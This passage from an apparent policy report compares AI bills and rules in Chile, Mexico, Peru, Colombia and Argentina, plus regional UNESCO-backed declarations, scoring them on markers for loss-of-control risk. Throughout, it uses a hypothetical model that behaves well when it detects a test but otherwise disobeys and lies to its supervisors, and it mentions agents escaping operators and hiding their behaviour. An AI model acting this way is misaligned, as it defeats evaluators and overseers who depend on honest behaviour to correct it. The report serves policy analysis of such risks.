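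A company supplying a high-risk system would have to assess the system's risks throughout its life, keep logs and let trained people supervise it. If the system broke these rules, Article 9 would require the company to switch it off, withdraw it or recall it immediately. This is the bill's most useful provision against dangerous systems, but it covers only the high-risk tier and relies on the company to act first.

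Reporting became voluntary under Article 13. Anyone who identifies a serious incident "may" report it to the data protection agency, which would then tell the company so that it could respond. Letting anyone report has some value, since a researcher or customer might notice a problem that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. But the developer, which usually knows most about the problem, would have no duty to report it.

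Boric's government chose the data protection agency as the enforcer because every AI system runs on data. That choice suits a loan-scoring program fed with personal records better than an agent that breaks into a computer network, whose actions can be dangerous even if no personal data is involved. The agency also had yet to begin work. In May 2024 it was still a proposal in Congress. Congress has since created it by law, but in October 2026 a Senate committee backed a bill to postpone that law by a year, until December 2027. The reasons, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), are that companies and public bodies need time to adapt and the agency needs time to write its rules.

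### What Boric's government saw as dangerous

In the message, Boric's government explained each ban by the right that the system might violate. It said that manipulation threatens people's will, biometric systems threaten privacy and could enable mass surveillance, and social scoring threatens equality before the law. It singled out harm to the honour, integrity and sexual development of children and adolescents. It added that other systems could cause similar harm if they failed or were misused, and that even a system working as designed could produce wrong or biased results.

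Two passages in the message come closer to discussing control. One says that the "speed, autonomy and opacity" of AI systems challenge traditional regulation. The other summarises the bill's human oversight principle, that every AI system, whatever its tier, should work in a way that lets people adequately control and supervise it. A regulator worried about loss of control could cite that principle. However, the message says that the ministry and the agency would put the principles into practice through guidance. It explains human oversight mainly as a way to detect errors and correct bias, and does not discuss systems that resist oversight.

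The Chilean government knew that other governments were asking for tests of advanced models. Its message described the voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies had made to the Biden administration in July 2023, which included letting outsiders test their systems and sharing information about risks with governments. But its summary of the EU AI Act mentioned only the four risk tiers and left out the chapter on general-purpose models. No title of the Chilean bill covers such models either. Lagomarsino had worked from the 2021 draft of the Act, which lacked that chapter, but the European Parliament had approved a text containing it by May 2024, so its absence from the government's bill looks more like a choice or an oversight.

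Chile's national AI policy does not seem to have led the drafters to consider AI that people cannot control. The science ministry published the policy in 2021 as a ten-year guide, after a government diagnosis called for more research, innovation and economic benefit from AI. According to Boric's message, the years since have brought a national AI centre, postgraduate scholarships, 5G networks and a doctoral programme. After an assessment with UNESCO, the ministry updated the policy's section on governance and ethics and rewrote the action plan to stress the adoption of AI and the protection of fundamental rights. Nothing in this account of the policy concerns loss of control over AI. Lagomarsino criticised the 2021 version for having no legal force.

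### Kast's government rewrites the bill

The two bills have since become one, which is now before the Senate. Its title, which also mentions robotics, comes from the 2023 motion, but its content comes mostly from the government's bill. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* describes the same four tiers, stricter duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order, and fines of up to 20,000 UTM (about US$1.4 million). A supervisory body would audit high-risk systems.

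T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that President José Antonio Kast's government would replace the whole text of Boric's bill and look to the United States and Singapore, whose policies it saw as encouraging investment. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous" in August 2026. In October she urged Chileans to leave fear behind, called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma, and warned against only observing the technology. Her planned text had no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

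Her critics raised two kinds of objection. Experts quoted in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Inside the government, the finance ministry, the ministry that deals with Congress and the president's own advisers found technical, legal and fiscal problems in her draft. One, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), was a tax break that would have let technology companies write off the full cost of investments at once. The dispute was about how to weigh people's rights against investment and the budget, and catastrophic risk does not seem to have played a part.

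The Senate's committee on science and the future had been waiting for the new text. When it did not arrive, the committee unanimously approved the general idea of the existing bill in early November and set a preliminary deadline of 4 December for amendments. The government submitted its substitute by that deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes the substitute as an "enabling" law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, concentrates on the state's own role, and leaves penalties to general and sector-specific laws. Minister Lincolao said that the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate". The tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain open for debate.

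If the Senate accepts the substitute, it will almost completely reverse the 2023 motion. But the committee voted unanimously in November for a bill inspired by the EU AI Act, so the senators may still want to keep parts of that bill.

Chilean deputies have meanwhile shown that they will regulate sufficiently concrete harms. In July 2026, 128 of them voted for the general idea of a separate bill against deepfakes. It would recognise a "right to digital integrity" and set requirements for platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

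### Why Mexico has no general AI law

Mexico's constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate, mostly in Article 73, and leaves to the states any power it does not expressly grant to federal authorities. AI is not on the list, but Congress can regulate it through subjects that are. According to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026), federal reforms already cover both the cloning of artists' voices and images and the algorithms that manage digital platform workers. A general law is harder because in Mexico such a law also divides responsibilities between the federation and the states.

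In July 2025, a special committee of Mexico's Senate published a working document proposing that Congress first amend Articles 3 and 73 of the constitution and then pass a General Law to Regulate and Promote Artificial Intelligence. The change to Article 73 would give Congress an express power over AI. The committee calculated that Congress would then have to bring 17 other legal texts into line. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber and the approval of most state legislatures, so this route is slow even for a governing party as strong as Morena.

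On 21 April 2026 the committee announced it was ready to present its bill. Nine days later it was still preparing a legal framework and a national plan to go with it, and the session ended that week without a bill reaching the floor.

In February 2026, without waiting for the committee, Morena senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz introduced a National Law to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence that does not start from a constitutional amendment. It would create a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to classify systems, set criteria for assessing their impact and coordinate a national system. The Senate sent the bill to committees, which had not approved it by late July. If it passed unchanged, a company fined by the agency could argue in court that Congress had no power to create the agency, much as a company might challenge the regulatory system in Brazil's bill. In the opinion article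 *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, Flores Alcántara (2026) agreed that Mexico needs to regulate AI but insisted that it do so with constitutional care, through cooperation between the federation and the states.

Morena returned to the constitutional question that summer. In July Ricardo Monreal, a leading Morena deputy, said that AI regulation would be a priority in the next ordinary session (Vázquez, *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*, 2026). On 6 August Gabriela Jiménez, the deputy coordinator of Morena's group in the Chamber of Deputies, proposed a constitutional amendment to let Congress pass AI laws. According to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026), it would change section XVII of Article 73, which already covers telecommunications and information technology. That section arguably gives Congress the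 power already, but an explicit mention of AI would remove any doubt.

The amendment's wording could affect the scope of a later law. Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) quotes it as covering "the use and implementation" of AI systems. Those words clearly cover a bank that screens borrowers with AI. They less clearly cover training a model or testing it before release, the stages at which the EU places many of its duties on the most capable models. This ambiguity makes little practical difference while companies train such models abroad, but it might matter if one began training them in Mexico.

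The amendment does not seem to have passed quickly. In mid-September a party group in the Chamber promised to support President Claudia Sheinbaum's call to regulate AI once "the constitutional reform", presumably the one on AI, had been approved (La República, *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). In early October the deputies were still setting up a committee on the subject (Castellanos, *Diputados alistan comisión para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

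### The dangers that Mexican politicians name

The Senate committee's draft uses much the same risk tiers as the European and Chilean texts, and would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring. Neither ban would cover a model that helps someone break into a computer network or design a weapon, unless a court interpreted manipulation very broadly.

Morena's deputies talk mostly about privacy and children. Claudia Rivera Vivanco, who introduced another of the party's bills in 2026, wants to protect privacy and human rights without holding AI back. Her bill would also require AI systems to meet transparency standards and help prevent corruption. Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial* reports that she welcomed Sheinbaum's plan for a public debate on digital platforms, focused especially on the mental health of children and adolescents. Sheinbaum's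 own proposal, which El Economista reported she was preparing in July, also concerned minors.

Morena also made regulating AI and social media a priority for the same session, and specialists responded that the result could be a law that encourages censorship, according to El Financiero's *Regulación de redes sociales y de IA* (2026). Their worry about too much government control over speech doesn't apply to a duty to test models for hacking ability. But if legislators put AI and social media in one bill, a dispute over free expression could keep the testing rules from passing.

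### The Chilean and Mexican texts on the five markers

The oldest of these texts does best. The Mexican columns follow El Economista's descriptions, and the full bills may contain more.

| Marker | Chile, 2023 motion | Chile, bill of May 2024 | Mexico, Senate draft of 2025 | Mexico, Ruiz bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | No. The nearest provision is the off button | No. The nearest is a principle that people can control every system | None reported | None reported |
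| Trigger | No. Permits apply to all systems | No. Duties depend on use | No. Duties depend on use | None reported |
| Tests | Partly. The commission may test any system | No. High-risk systems need continuous risk assessment | None reported | Partly at most. The agency sets criteria for assessing impact |
| Incident reports | Yes, including near misses | No. Reporting is voluntary | None reported | None reported |
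| Evaluating body | Partly. The commission could test models, but its members are unpaid | No. The data protection agency enforces the law | None reported | Partly at most. The new agency classifies systems |

The motion scores well, though there is no sign that Lagomarsino was thinking about frontier models. He wanted the state to examine every AI system, which would have included them. Its score is therefore a poor measure of concern about loss of control. The motion does show that a legislature can, for other reasons, create powers useful against that risk.

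Lincolao's substitute would probably score lower than the bill it replaces. It requires no prior authorisation, and its penalties come from other laws, so an authority could punish someone only for breaching a duty in one of those laws. The substitute's focus on the state leaves one possible means of control, since a government can refuse to buy a model it considers unsafe.

### The deceptive model in Santiago and Mexico City

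The American model from the Brazilian example behaves well when it detects a test, but otherwise sometimes disobeys and lies about it. Under the 2023 motion, the company would have needed a permit before anyone in Chile could use the model. The commission's tests might have found nothing, because the model would have recognised them. But the company would have had to give the commission all the information it needed for its evaluation, and would have lost the permit if that information was misleading or incomplete. If the company's evaluators had discovered the deception later, the company could hardly have denied that it was a malfunction, and the commission would have had to suspend the model immediately.

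The suspension would also have prevented every Chilean hospital and business that relied on the model from using it for up to 15 days. A foreign company with no office in Chile could have ignored the order, leaving the commission to punish the Chileans who kept using the model.

Boric's bill would give the authorities less information and less power to act. The company would need no permit and would not have to tell anyone what its evaluators had found. An employee or an outside researcher could report the deception to the data protection agency if it met the bill's definition of a serious incident and the agency was operating by then. If a Chilean hospital used the model for a purpose on the high-risk list, the hospital and its supplier would have to ensure that people could supervise it. That would be difficult with a model that lies to its supervisors, and Article 9 would then require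 them to switch it off. As in Brazil, a start-up that used the same model to write software would probably have no such duty.

The bill's reach abroad is also uncertain. The 2024 version applies when someone uses an AI system's output in Chile, which would include output from a chatbot run from California. The Senate's explanation in November 2026, as CNN Chile reported it, refers to Chilean companies and to foreign ones "domiciled in Chile". That may be only a loose summary, but if it is accurate, an American developer that sells access over the internet might fall outside the law, and the authorities would have to act against its Chilean customers.

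Under Lincolao's substitute, the outcome would depend on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. A consumer authority might act if the company had advertised the model as reliable, and a health regulator might act if a hospital used it. If the model had not yet harmed anyone in Chile, it is hard to see which authority would be responsible for it.

Mexico has no general AI law. Its rules on cloned voices and platform work would not cover the model unless a delivery company used it to manage couriers. Ruiz's bill would change this more than the Senate's draft, because the new agency could classify the model and fine the company in proportion to the violation's effects and the company's profit from it. For a developer with billions in revenue, the fine could far exceed Chile's maximum of US$1.4 million. But the agency would first have to show that the company had broken a rule, and a rule against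 deceiving evaluators would have to come from criteria that nobody has written yet.

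## Do other countries in the region treat advanced AI differently?

Mostly they do not. Peru has general AI rules in force, and Colombia and Argentina have bills. All of these classify AI by how dangerous its use is, as the older part of the EU AI Act does. None bases duties on a model's capability or the computing power behind it. But two of the texts contain unusual clauses on human control. Peru's rules count a dangerous use of AI as high-risk if people would find it very hard to supervise. A bill in Argentina would require every AI supplier and user to have a way to suspend or disconnect a system that behaves strangely.

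### Peru's bans and high-risk uses

Peru's Congress passed Law 31814 in 2023 to promote the use of AI. The law sets out principles and leaves the detail to a regulation, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025). The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Osterling. Peru was the first country in Latin America with a legal framework specifically for AI, according to *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a study by CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression in Buenos Aires.

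Article 23 of the regulation bans AI systems intended for any of six purposes:

- deceiving or manipulating people so that they cannot decide freely;
- creating an autonomous capacity to kill or injure people, without human supervision, "in the civil sphere";
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on rights;
- inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, or scoring people in ways that lead to discrimination;
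- categorising people through live biometric identification in public places;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality.

The police may still use live identification in preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes, including murder, extortion and illegal mining. CELE objects that the police would not need a judge's permission, which Brazil's bill requires, and could end up identifying people at protests.

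Article 22 describes prohibited uses more broadly, as those with an irreversible, significant and negative impact on people's rights or well-being. A catastrophe caused by AI would fit that description. But Article 23 identifies banned systems by their intended purpose, and nobody intends a system to escape its operators' control. The reference to irreversible harm therefore probably adds little to the six bans.

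Peru's high-risk list covers AI used in decisions about hiring, credit, schooling, welfare and health care, and AI that manages critical national assets such as energy, water, telecommunications and banking. The entry on critical assets has no exception for systems that run the service, unlike its equivalent in Brazil's bill. Peru also classifies AI that reads people's emotions at work or at school as high-risk, while the EU bans it with narrow exceptions.

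The last item on the list is the most relevant to loss of control. It covers any use that puts life, physical safety, freedom, dignity or fundamental rights at risk and involves either a high probability of discrimination or "high complexity for human supervision". Brazil's bill has a similar criterion, but mainly to guide regulators who want to add uses to its list, whereas Peru's applies directly. In Peru, an AI agent that adjusted hospital equipment too quickly for staff to follow would be high-risk from the day the hospital installed it. Peru classifies uses rather than models, so the same model would not be high-risk if it were writing advertisements.

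Companies with high-risk systems must keep a record of how each system works, the data it uses and its expected effects. Where decisions could significantly affect health, education, justice, finance or access to basic services, trained staff must supervise the system and be able to stop, correct or overrule it. Their training must teach them not to be swayed by the system's results, a risk that also worried Senator Gomes in Brazil.

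Public bodies must assess the impact of a high-risk system before they develop or introduce it. For companies the assessment is voluntary, and the government promises official recognition to those that do one. A company can therefore skip the assessment most likely to show that its staff could not control the system.

### Deadlines and enforcement in Peru

The bans have applied since January 2026, but most duties on companies take effect in stages, depending on the sector in which they use AI. The duties for health, education, justice, security, and economy and finance took effect on 10 September 2026. Transport, commerce and labour follow in September 2027, then production, agriculture, energy and mining in 2028, and all other uses in 2029. Small firms get at least two years and the smallest get three. National government bodies had until September 2026, while regional governments have another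 year, larger municipalities have two, and the smallest municipalities may opt out.

Because a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, its developer would probably have no duties until September 2029, except where someone uses the model in a sector with an earlier deadline. Companies that use AI to run power stations, where a system beyond human control could do great damage, have until September 2028.

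The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, oversees the rules. It can request information, issue technical alerts and give binding interpretations, but under the regulation it cannot fine a company or order a system off the market. It must refer suspected breaches to other authorities, such as the data protection authority, and report to the comptroller general any officials who ignore the rules. Members of the public can report misuse through a government website. The government provided no new money for this work.

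In *Ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza*, a bill from February 2026, congressman Jiménez Heredia argued that the lack of enforceable oversight leaves a significant institutional gap. His bill would make breaches punishable under each sector's rules, require companies to assess high-risk systems before using them, and create a public register that includes incidents. He observed in his explanation of the bill that even developers may be unable to explain how complex models reach their results. He was mainly concerned with bias, accountability and fundamental rights, but a register of incidents would also help an authority looking for signs of a system escaping control.

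Enforcement is too recent to judge, since by early December the duties had applied to companies in those five sectors for less than three months. Two days before the first deadline, Montezuma (2026) described it in a newspaper column, *Tablero digital 2026*, as the first compulsory one under the law. In *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA*, Ramirez Huancayo (2026) expected it to bring closer control of bank lending.

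If a Peruvian clinic used the deceptive American model from the earlier examples to help diagnose patients, it would need staff who could stop or overrule the model, which would be difficult if the model lied about its actions. The regulation would not require the clinic or the developer to report the deception. If the secretariat heard about it anyway, it could ask for information, warn users and alert the health authorities, but those authorities could act only if they had their own power to do so.

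CELE also criticises the regulation's ban on manipulation as vague enough to discourage legitimate persuasion, and wants free expression to be an explicit limit on the use of AI. It argues that the duty to be transparent about high-risk systems falls mainly on private companies. That seems mistaken, since the regulation counts public bodies among developers and users of AI and sets deadlines for them to meet the same duty. CELE compares the regulation with the EU Act on banned uses, free expression and high-risk systems, but leaves out the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, where the two differ most on advanced AI.

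The government has since adopted a national AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. Andina's *Peru* (2026), a report by the state news agency, describes it as a plan to organise, promote and oversee AI across the public sector. Every public body must appoint an AI officer to coordinate its plans and oversee its systems, and must then write an action plan covering at least three years. The officers could become useful contacts in an AI emergency, though their main work will be introducing the technology and maintaining its ethical and technical standards.

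### Autonomous weapons in Peru

Peru bans autonomous weapons, but Article 4 of its AI regulation exempts AI used for defence and national security. The exemption applies only if the use respects several of the regulation's principles, including safety, human supervision and the protection of fundamental rights. Brazil's bill exempts systems used solely for national defence without any such condition.

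If the Peruvian army deployed a drone that chose and attacked targets with nobody supervising it, the army would fail the supervision condition for its exemption, and the regulation would apply to the drone. Even then, the army might not be breaking the ban, which is limited to the civil sphere. In the Spanish text, that phrase could refer either to where a weapon is used or to the people it endangers. Under the first reading, the ban would not apply on the battlefield, but under the second, the army would break it by endangering civilians.

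The uncertainty matters because many people who worry about catastrophic AI risk worry most about its military use. Experts surveyed in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, ranked military use as the most severe catastrophic risk, ahead of broad social disruption. A weapon that attacks without supervision isn't necessarily out of control, since it may be doing exactly what its commanders want. But if it selected the wrong target, there might be nobody able to stop it.

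### Colombia: presidential warnings and a conventional bill

Gustavo Petro, Colombia's president from 2022 until August 2026, linked AI to the survival of humanity in his speeches. This is existential risk language, though it does not necessarily refer to loss of control.

The bill Petro's government proposed, 043 of 2025, is much more conventional than his warnings. It sorts AI systems into risk tiers on the European model and has no provision on loss of control. It also has no specific rules for the most capable models, such as duties that begin at a given level of capability or computing power.

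The bill was still under discussion on 15 June 2026, according to CELE. Colombia's legislative year ends on 20 June, and a bill that has not passed its first committee debate by then lapses. It is unclear whether this bill survived. Even if it did, the government that wrote it is no longer in office, because a new Congress took office in July and a new president in August.

Colombia also has a national AI policy, CONPES 4144, which a council of ministers and planning officials approved in February 2025. It runs to 2030 and covers ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, research, skills, risk reduction, and AI adoption. A CONPES document coordinates the work and spending of public bodies, so it could fund research on advanced models but could not require a private developer to test one.

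### Argentina: light regulation and a bill on "ultimate control"

Argentina's government under President Javier Milei prefers to regulate AI as little as possible. On that view, the main danger is that rules will drive away investment. Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills anyway. CELE lists seven introduced between 2023 and 2024, none of which had passed by June 2026.

The deputy Juan Fernando Brügge wrote one of the seven. In July 2026 he introduced a revised version, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen jurídico aplicable para el uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), which no other deputy signed. He warns mainly that people will suffer from automated decisions for which nobody takes responsibility. He also objects to the concentration of algorithms, data and infrastructure in a few hands.

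One of the bill's stated aims is to ensure that human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", keeps the direction, supervision and ultimate control of AI systems. Other texts in the region require people to supervise AI, but they don't make ultimate control a purpose of the law. Brügge's reasons are partly religious. He cites Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, for the argument that AI lacks a moral conscience and so cannot replace human judgement or responsibility. This argument against handing decisions over to machines would hold even if people could switch off every machine at any moment, so it is different from the fear that people will lose the ability to intervene.

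Article 9 is more practical. It would require suppliers and users of AI in every risk tier to have procedures for detecting failures, unusual behaviour, attacks and incidents, so that they could suspend, block or disconnect a system in time. This improves on the off button in Chile's 2023 motion, which would be of little use if nobody noticed a problem. The procedures could still fail, since a capable system might hide its behaviour.

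The same article would require suppliers and users to immediately notify the authority and the people concerned of errors, failures and incidents that could affect people's rights, even before any harm occurs. But like the Chilean motion, the clause sets no minimum level of seriousness, so reports of serious incidents might get lost among notices of everyday chatbot errors.

Other parts of the bill are closer to the European model. The bill bans social scoring, and allows live biometric identification in public only where a specific federal law and a judge permit it. It also bans systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Its ban on manipulation is wider than Brazil's, because it covers systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways even if nobody designed them to. Unlike Brazil's bill and Peru's regulation, Brügge's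 bill does not ban autonomous weapons.

Article 12 would require developers of general-purpose models to document each model's architecture, training, capabilities and limitations, give other companies the information they need to build on it safely and legally, publish a summary of the training data, and respect intellectual property. The EU has much the same requirements for ordinary general-purpose models. Brügge left out the EU's additional tier for models with systemic risk, which the EU defines by capability, along with that tier's requirements for adversarial testing and protection against theft. He probably knew about the tier, since he had followed European law closely enough to describe the reform of June 2026.

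The National Institute of Industrial Technology (INTI) would enforce the law. It could certify that systems follow the law's principles, keep a public register of high-risk systems, and suspend or ban a system that affected people's rights. Developers would have to register a high-risk system before selling it and publish an assessment of its effects on human rights. An advisory council of specialists in ethics, technology and human rights would review projects at INTI's request. INTI may be better placed to test models than a data protection agency because it already deals with industrial technology, but the bill does not give it staff or money for testing.

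The maximum fine would be 1,000 *argentinos oro*, a gold coin used as a unit of account in Argentine law. That is roughly US$1 million at 2026 gold prices, a small sum for a frontier developer, which could lose more from a ban. Brügge also wanted foreign companies to answer to Argentine courts, so the bill would void any clause in a standard consumer contract that sends AI disputes to a foreign court or applies foreign law to them. A consumer in Córdoba could then sue an American developer in Argentina, but might still need a foreign court's help to collect the money.

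The deceptive model would face stricter rules in Argentina under this bill than in Peru. It would be exempt before release, since the bill excludes research and testing outside real conditions. Once the model was on the market, its developer would have to disclose any known deception when describing the model's limitations. If the deception could affect people's rights, the developer would also have to notify INTI immediately, even if no one used the model for a high-risk purpose. If the deception led users to make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, INTI could treat the model as manipulative and ban it.

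None of this will happen unless Congress passes the bill, and Milei could still veto it. The region's largest community of AI safety researchers is also in Argentina, but the people Brügge acknowledges are specialists in privacy, data protection and digital rights. That may explain why the bill covers personal data and explanations of automated decisions in detail but doesn't mention tests for deception or hacking ability.

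### El Salvador, Uruguay and Costa Rica

El Salvador has passed a law, Decree 234, to attract the AI industry. It creates a national AI agency whose role is largely to encourage the technology. According to CELE, the government had not issued the law's detailed regulations by June 2026. An agency with this mandate could still hire people who understand advanced models, but it might hesitate to restrict companies it had invited into the country.

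Uruguay's first AI strategy, from 2020, focused on the state's own use of AI in digital government, and its 2024 strategy extends beyond the public sector. Costa Rica's strategy for 2024 to 2027 emphasises ethics, and a general AI bill (23771) was pending there in June 2026. Costa Rica has campaigned abroad for limits on autonomous weapons but has not made the control of advanced AI a comparable priority at home.

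### Peru, Colombia and Argentina on the five markers

The Colombian column relies on secondhand descriptions of the bill, and the full text may contain more.

| Marker | Peru, regulation of 2025 (in force) | Colombia, bill 043 of 2025 | Argentina, Brügge bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | No. The nearest provision covers uses that people find hard to supervise | No | Partly. The bill aims to preserve ultimate human control |
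| Trigger | No. Duties depend on use | No. The duties on general-purpose models apply to all of them |
| Tests | Partly at most. Public bodies must audit the security of their systems | None reported | Partly. Developers must document capabilities and limitations, but the bill does not mention dangerous ones |
| Incident reports | No. Public bodies manage incidents internally, and anyone may send an alert | None reported | Yes, with no minimum level of seriousness |
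| Evaluating body | No. The secretariat can ask for information and issue alerts | None reported | Partly. INTI can certify systems, but evaluating frontier models is not among its tasks |

The Argentine bill scores slightly higher than Brazil's. Its score on the first marker is generous, since Brügge was thinking about moral responsibility, not machines that evade correction. Still, the law would contain the words "ultimate control", and a judge or a later government could apply them to such machines.

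Peru scores lowest of the countries whose full texts are available, but its rules are the only ones in the table that are binding today. A hospital or bank in Lima must already have staff who can stop a high-risk system. Argentina's duty to disconnect a misbehaving system is broader but not yet binding.

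## What risks do UNESCO and regional declarations put first?

Latin American and Caribbean ministers have approved a series of declarations on AI since 2023, most of them based on a recommendation from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. They give priority to the risks of discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, environmental damage and dependence on foreign technology. The Santiago and Montevideo declarations, which began the series on AI ethics, do not mention AI systems escaping human control. In Santiago, the ministers promised to anticipate scenarios that nobody had yet imagined, but the work they planned afterwards dealt with familiar ones. In a 2026 position paper, civil society groups and universities discuss frontier models more explicitly and call for Latin American laboratories that can test AI systems.

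### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in November 2021. It is not a treaty and does not legally bind governments. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the Recommendation calls for fairness, privacy, transparency and continuous assessment of AI's effects on people, the economy and the environment, among other things. Under it, governments should also ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal liability for an AI system to human beings, and people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

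These last two rules concern what people hand over to machines. A hospital breaks the rule on life and death if it lets a program decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed without a doctor making the final choice, even if the program does exactly what the hospital wants. If an agent escapes its operator and copies itself to other computers, nobody has handed it the decision to do so. A court could still hold the developer liable, but that would not stop the agent.

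### Santiago and the scenarios nobody had imagined

Ministers and senior officials from the region took up the Recommendation in Santiago in October 2023, with support from UNESCO and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Twenty countries signed the resulting declaration, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023).

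The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) says that some uses of AI endanger human rights and cause fear and uncertainty about work, privacy, democracy and new inequalities. It warns that AI without safeguards can reinforce discrimination and gender bias. It also objects to Latin Americans supplying only raw data and poorly valued annotation work, a point it takes from the Montevideo declaration of March 2023. It adds that developing countries have been absent or badly represented where the rules for technology are made.

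Two passages come closest to addressing loss of control. One is the principle of "human supervision and decision", which appears without explanation in a list of about a dozen principles. In the other, the ministers say that "many scenarios are still unthought-of", as at earlier moments in the history of technology, and call it imperative to anticipate them, analyse them with scientists and inform the public. Taken literally, that would cover an AI system that nobody can switch off, but the ministers named no such scenario and assigned nobody to look for one.

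The signatories also agreed to consider whether they needed new laws, including rules that apply before harm occurs. Such rules are better suited to the risk of losing control of AI than correcting systems after release, the approach Senator Gomes later preferred in Brazil. However, the principles meant to guide this analysis came largely from UNESCO, as did most of its concerns.

The main institutional promise was a working group, led by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. CAF said at the time that the region should act as a bloc and move quickly to identify and manage risks. A year later the ministers kept the working group as a permanent forum but did not mention the council, which seems to have been dropped.

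### Two roadmaps

At the second summit, in October 2024, ministers approved *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024). It refers to "current and potential" risks at every stage of an AI system's life, wording broad enough to include a model that becomes dangerous during training. The declaration also stresses each country's right to set its own policy.

The ministers approved a plan of work too, the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). It shows their priorities better than the declaration does, because it lists 11 products that the working group was to deliver, nearly all within 12 months:

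- on governance, a survey of the region's AI rules, a method for drafting and supervising such rules, and a way to coordinate against disinformation;
- on skills and work, a framework for AI literacy and workshops for political leaders;
- on vulnerable groups, guidelines on gender and a study of racism in AI used for public security;
- on the environment, a guide to using AI against disasters and environmental damage, and a study of the damage that AI itself does;
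- on infrastructure, a study of demand for high-performance computing and recommendations on data for training algorithms.

The planned study of racism fits cases such as the facial recognition pilot in Rio de Janeiro. The roadmap supports the emphasis on work by citing an estimate that automation threatens more than 25% of the region's jobs, compared with an average of 14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

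None of the 11 products involves testing an advanced model. The method for drafting rules could have included a threshold based on capability, but the roadmap does not call for one. It discusses large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mainly in two places, once as a drain on electricity and once as a reason for the region to acquire more computing power.

Ministers had taken a similar view two months earlier in Colombia, where 17 countries backed the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024). They agreed to share good practice on building "general-purpose and advanced" models in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that reflect the region's cultures. So in 2024, governments saw the most advanced AI largely as something the region lacked. This view need not conflict with safety, since engineers who can build such models are also likely to be good at testing them.

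It is hard to tell how much of the first roadmap the working group completed. According to the summary in OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), the ministers later credited the group with progress on regional tools for AI governance, but the summary does not say which products exist. The ministers had agreed in Montevideo to meet every year, but the third summit took place 20 months later, in Santo Domingo in June 2026.

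UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) describes that summit as a further step, with concrete priorities for 2026 and 2027. The new roadmap keeps the same five areas and again allows 12 months. According to the OECD, its products include a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, a rapid response playbook, an open course on gender and AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and studies of technological infrastructure. The Dominican Republic now chairs the working group, after Chile and Uruguay, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

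Disinformation has become the most prominent topic. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, explained in SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that frequent elections and heavy use of social networks increasingly expose Latin America to false content that AI amplifies. She also raised concerns about biased algorithms, lost jobs and the energy that data centres use, and said these weigh most on women, Indigenous and Afro-Caribbean communities, informal workers and children.

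Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that no mathematical method can separate a generative model's true statements from its false ones, and that nobody working in AI knows the solution. She is describing a present harm, but it has something in common with the worry about loss of control, since in both cases developers sell a system with a flaw they do not know how to remove.

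The playbook is planned for disinformation, but it may turn out to be the most useful product for a control emergency. When false videos spread before an election, officials in several countries have to work out what is happening, decide whom to call and warn the public within hours. They would have to do much the same if an AI agent broke into a regional bank's networks, but they would also need people who could trace the agent and shut it down.

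### Sovereignty and dissent in Madrid

Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, noticed that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the Santo Domingo agreement. The Montevideo Declaration had described the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

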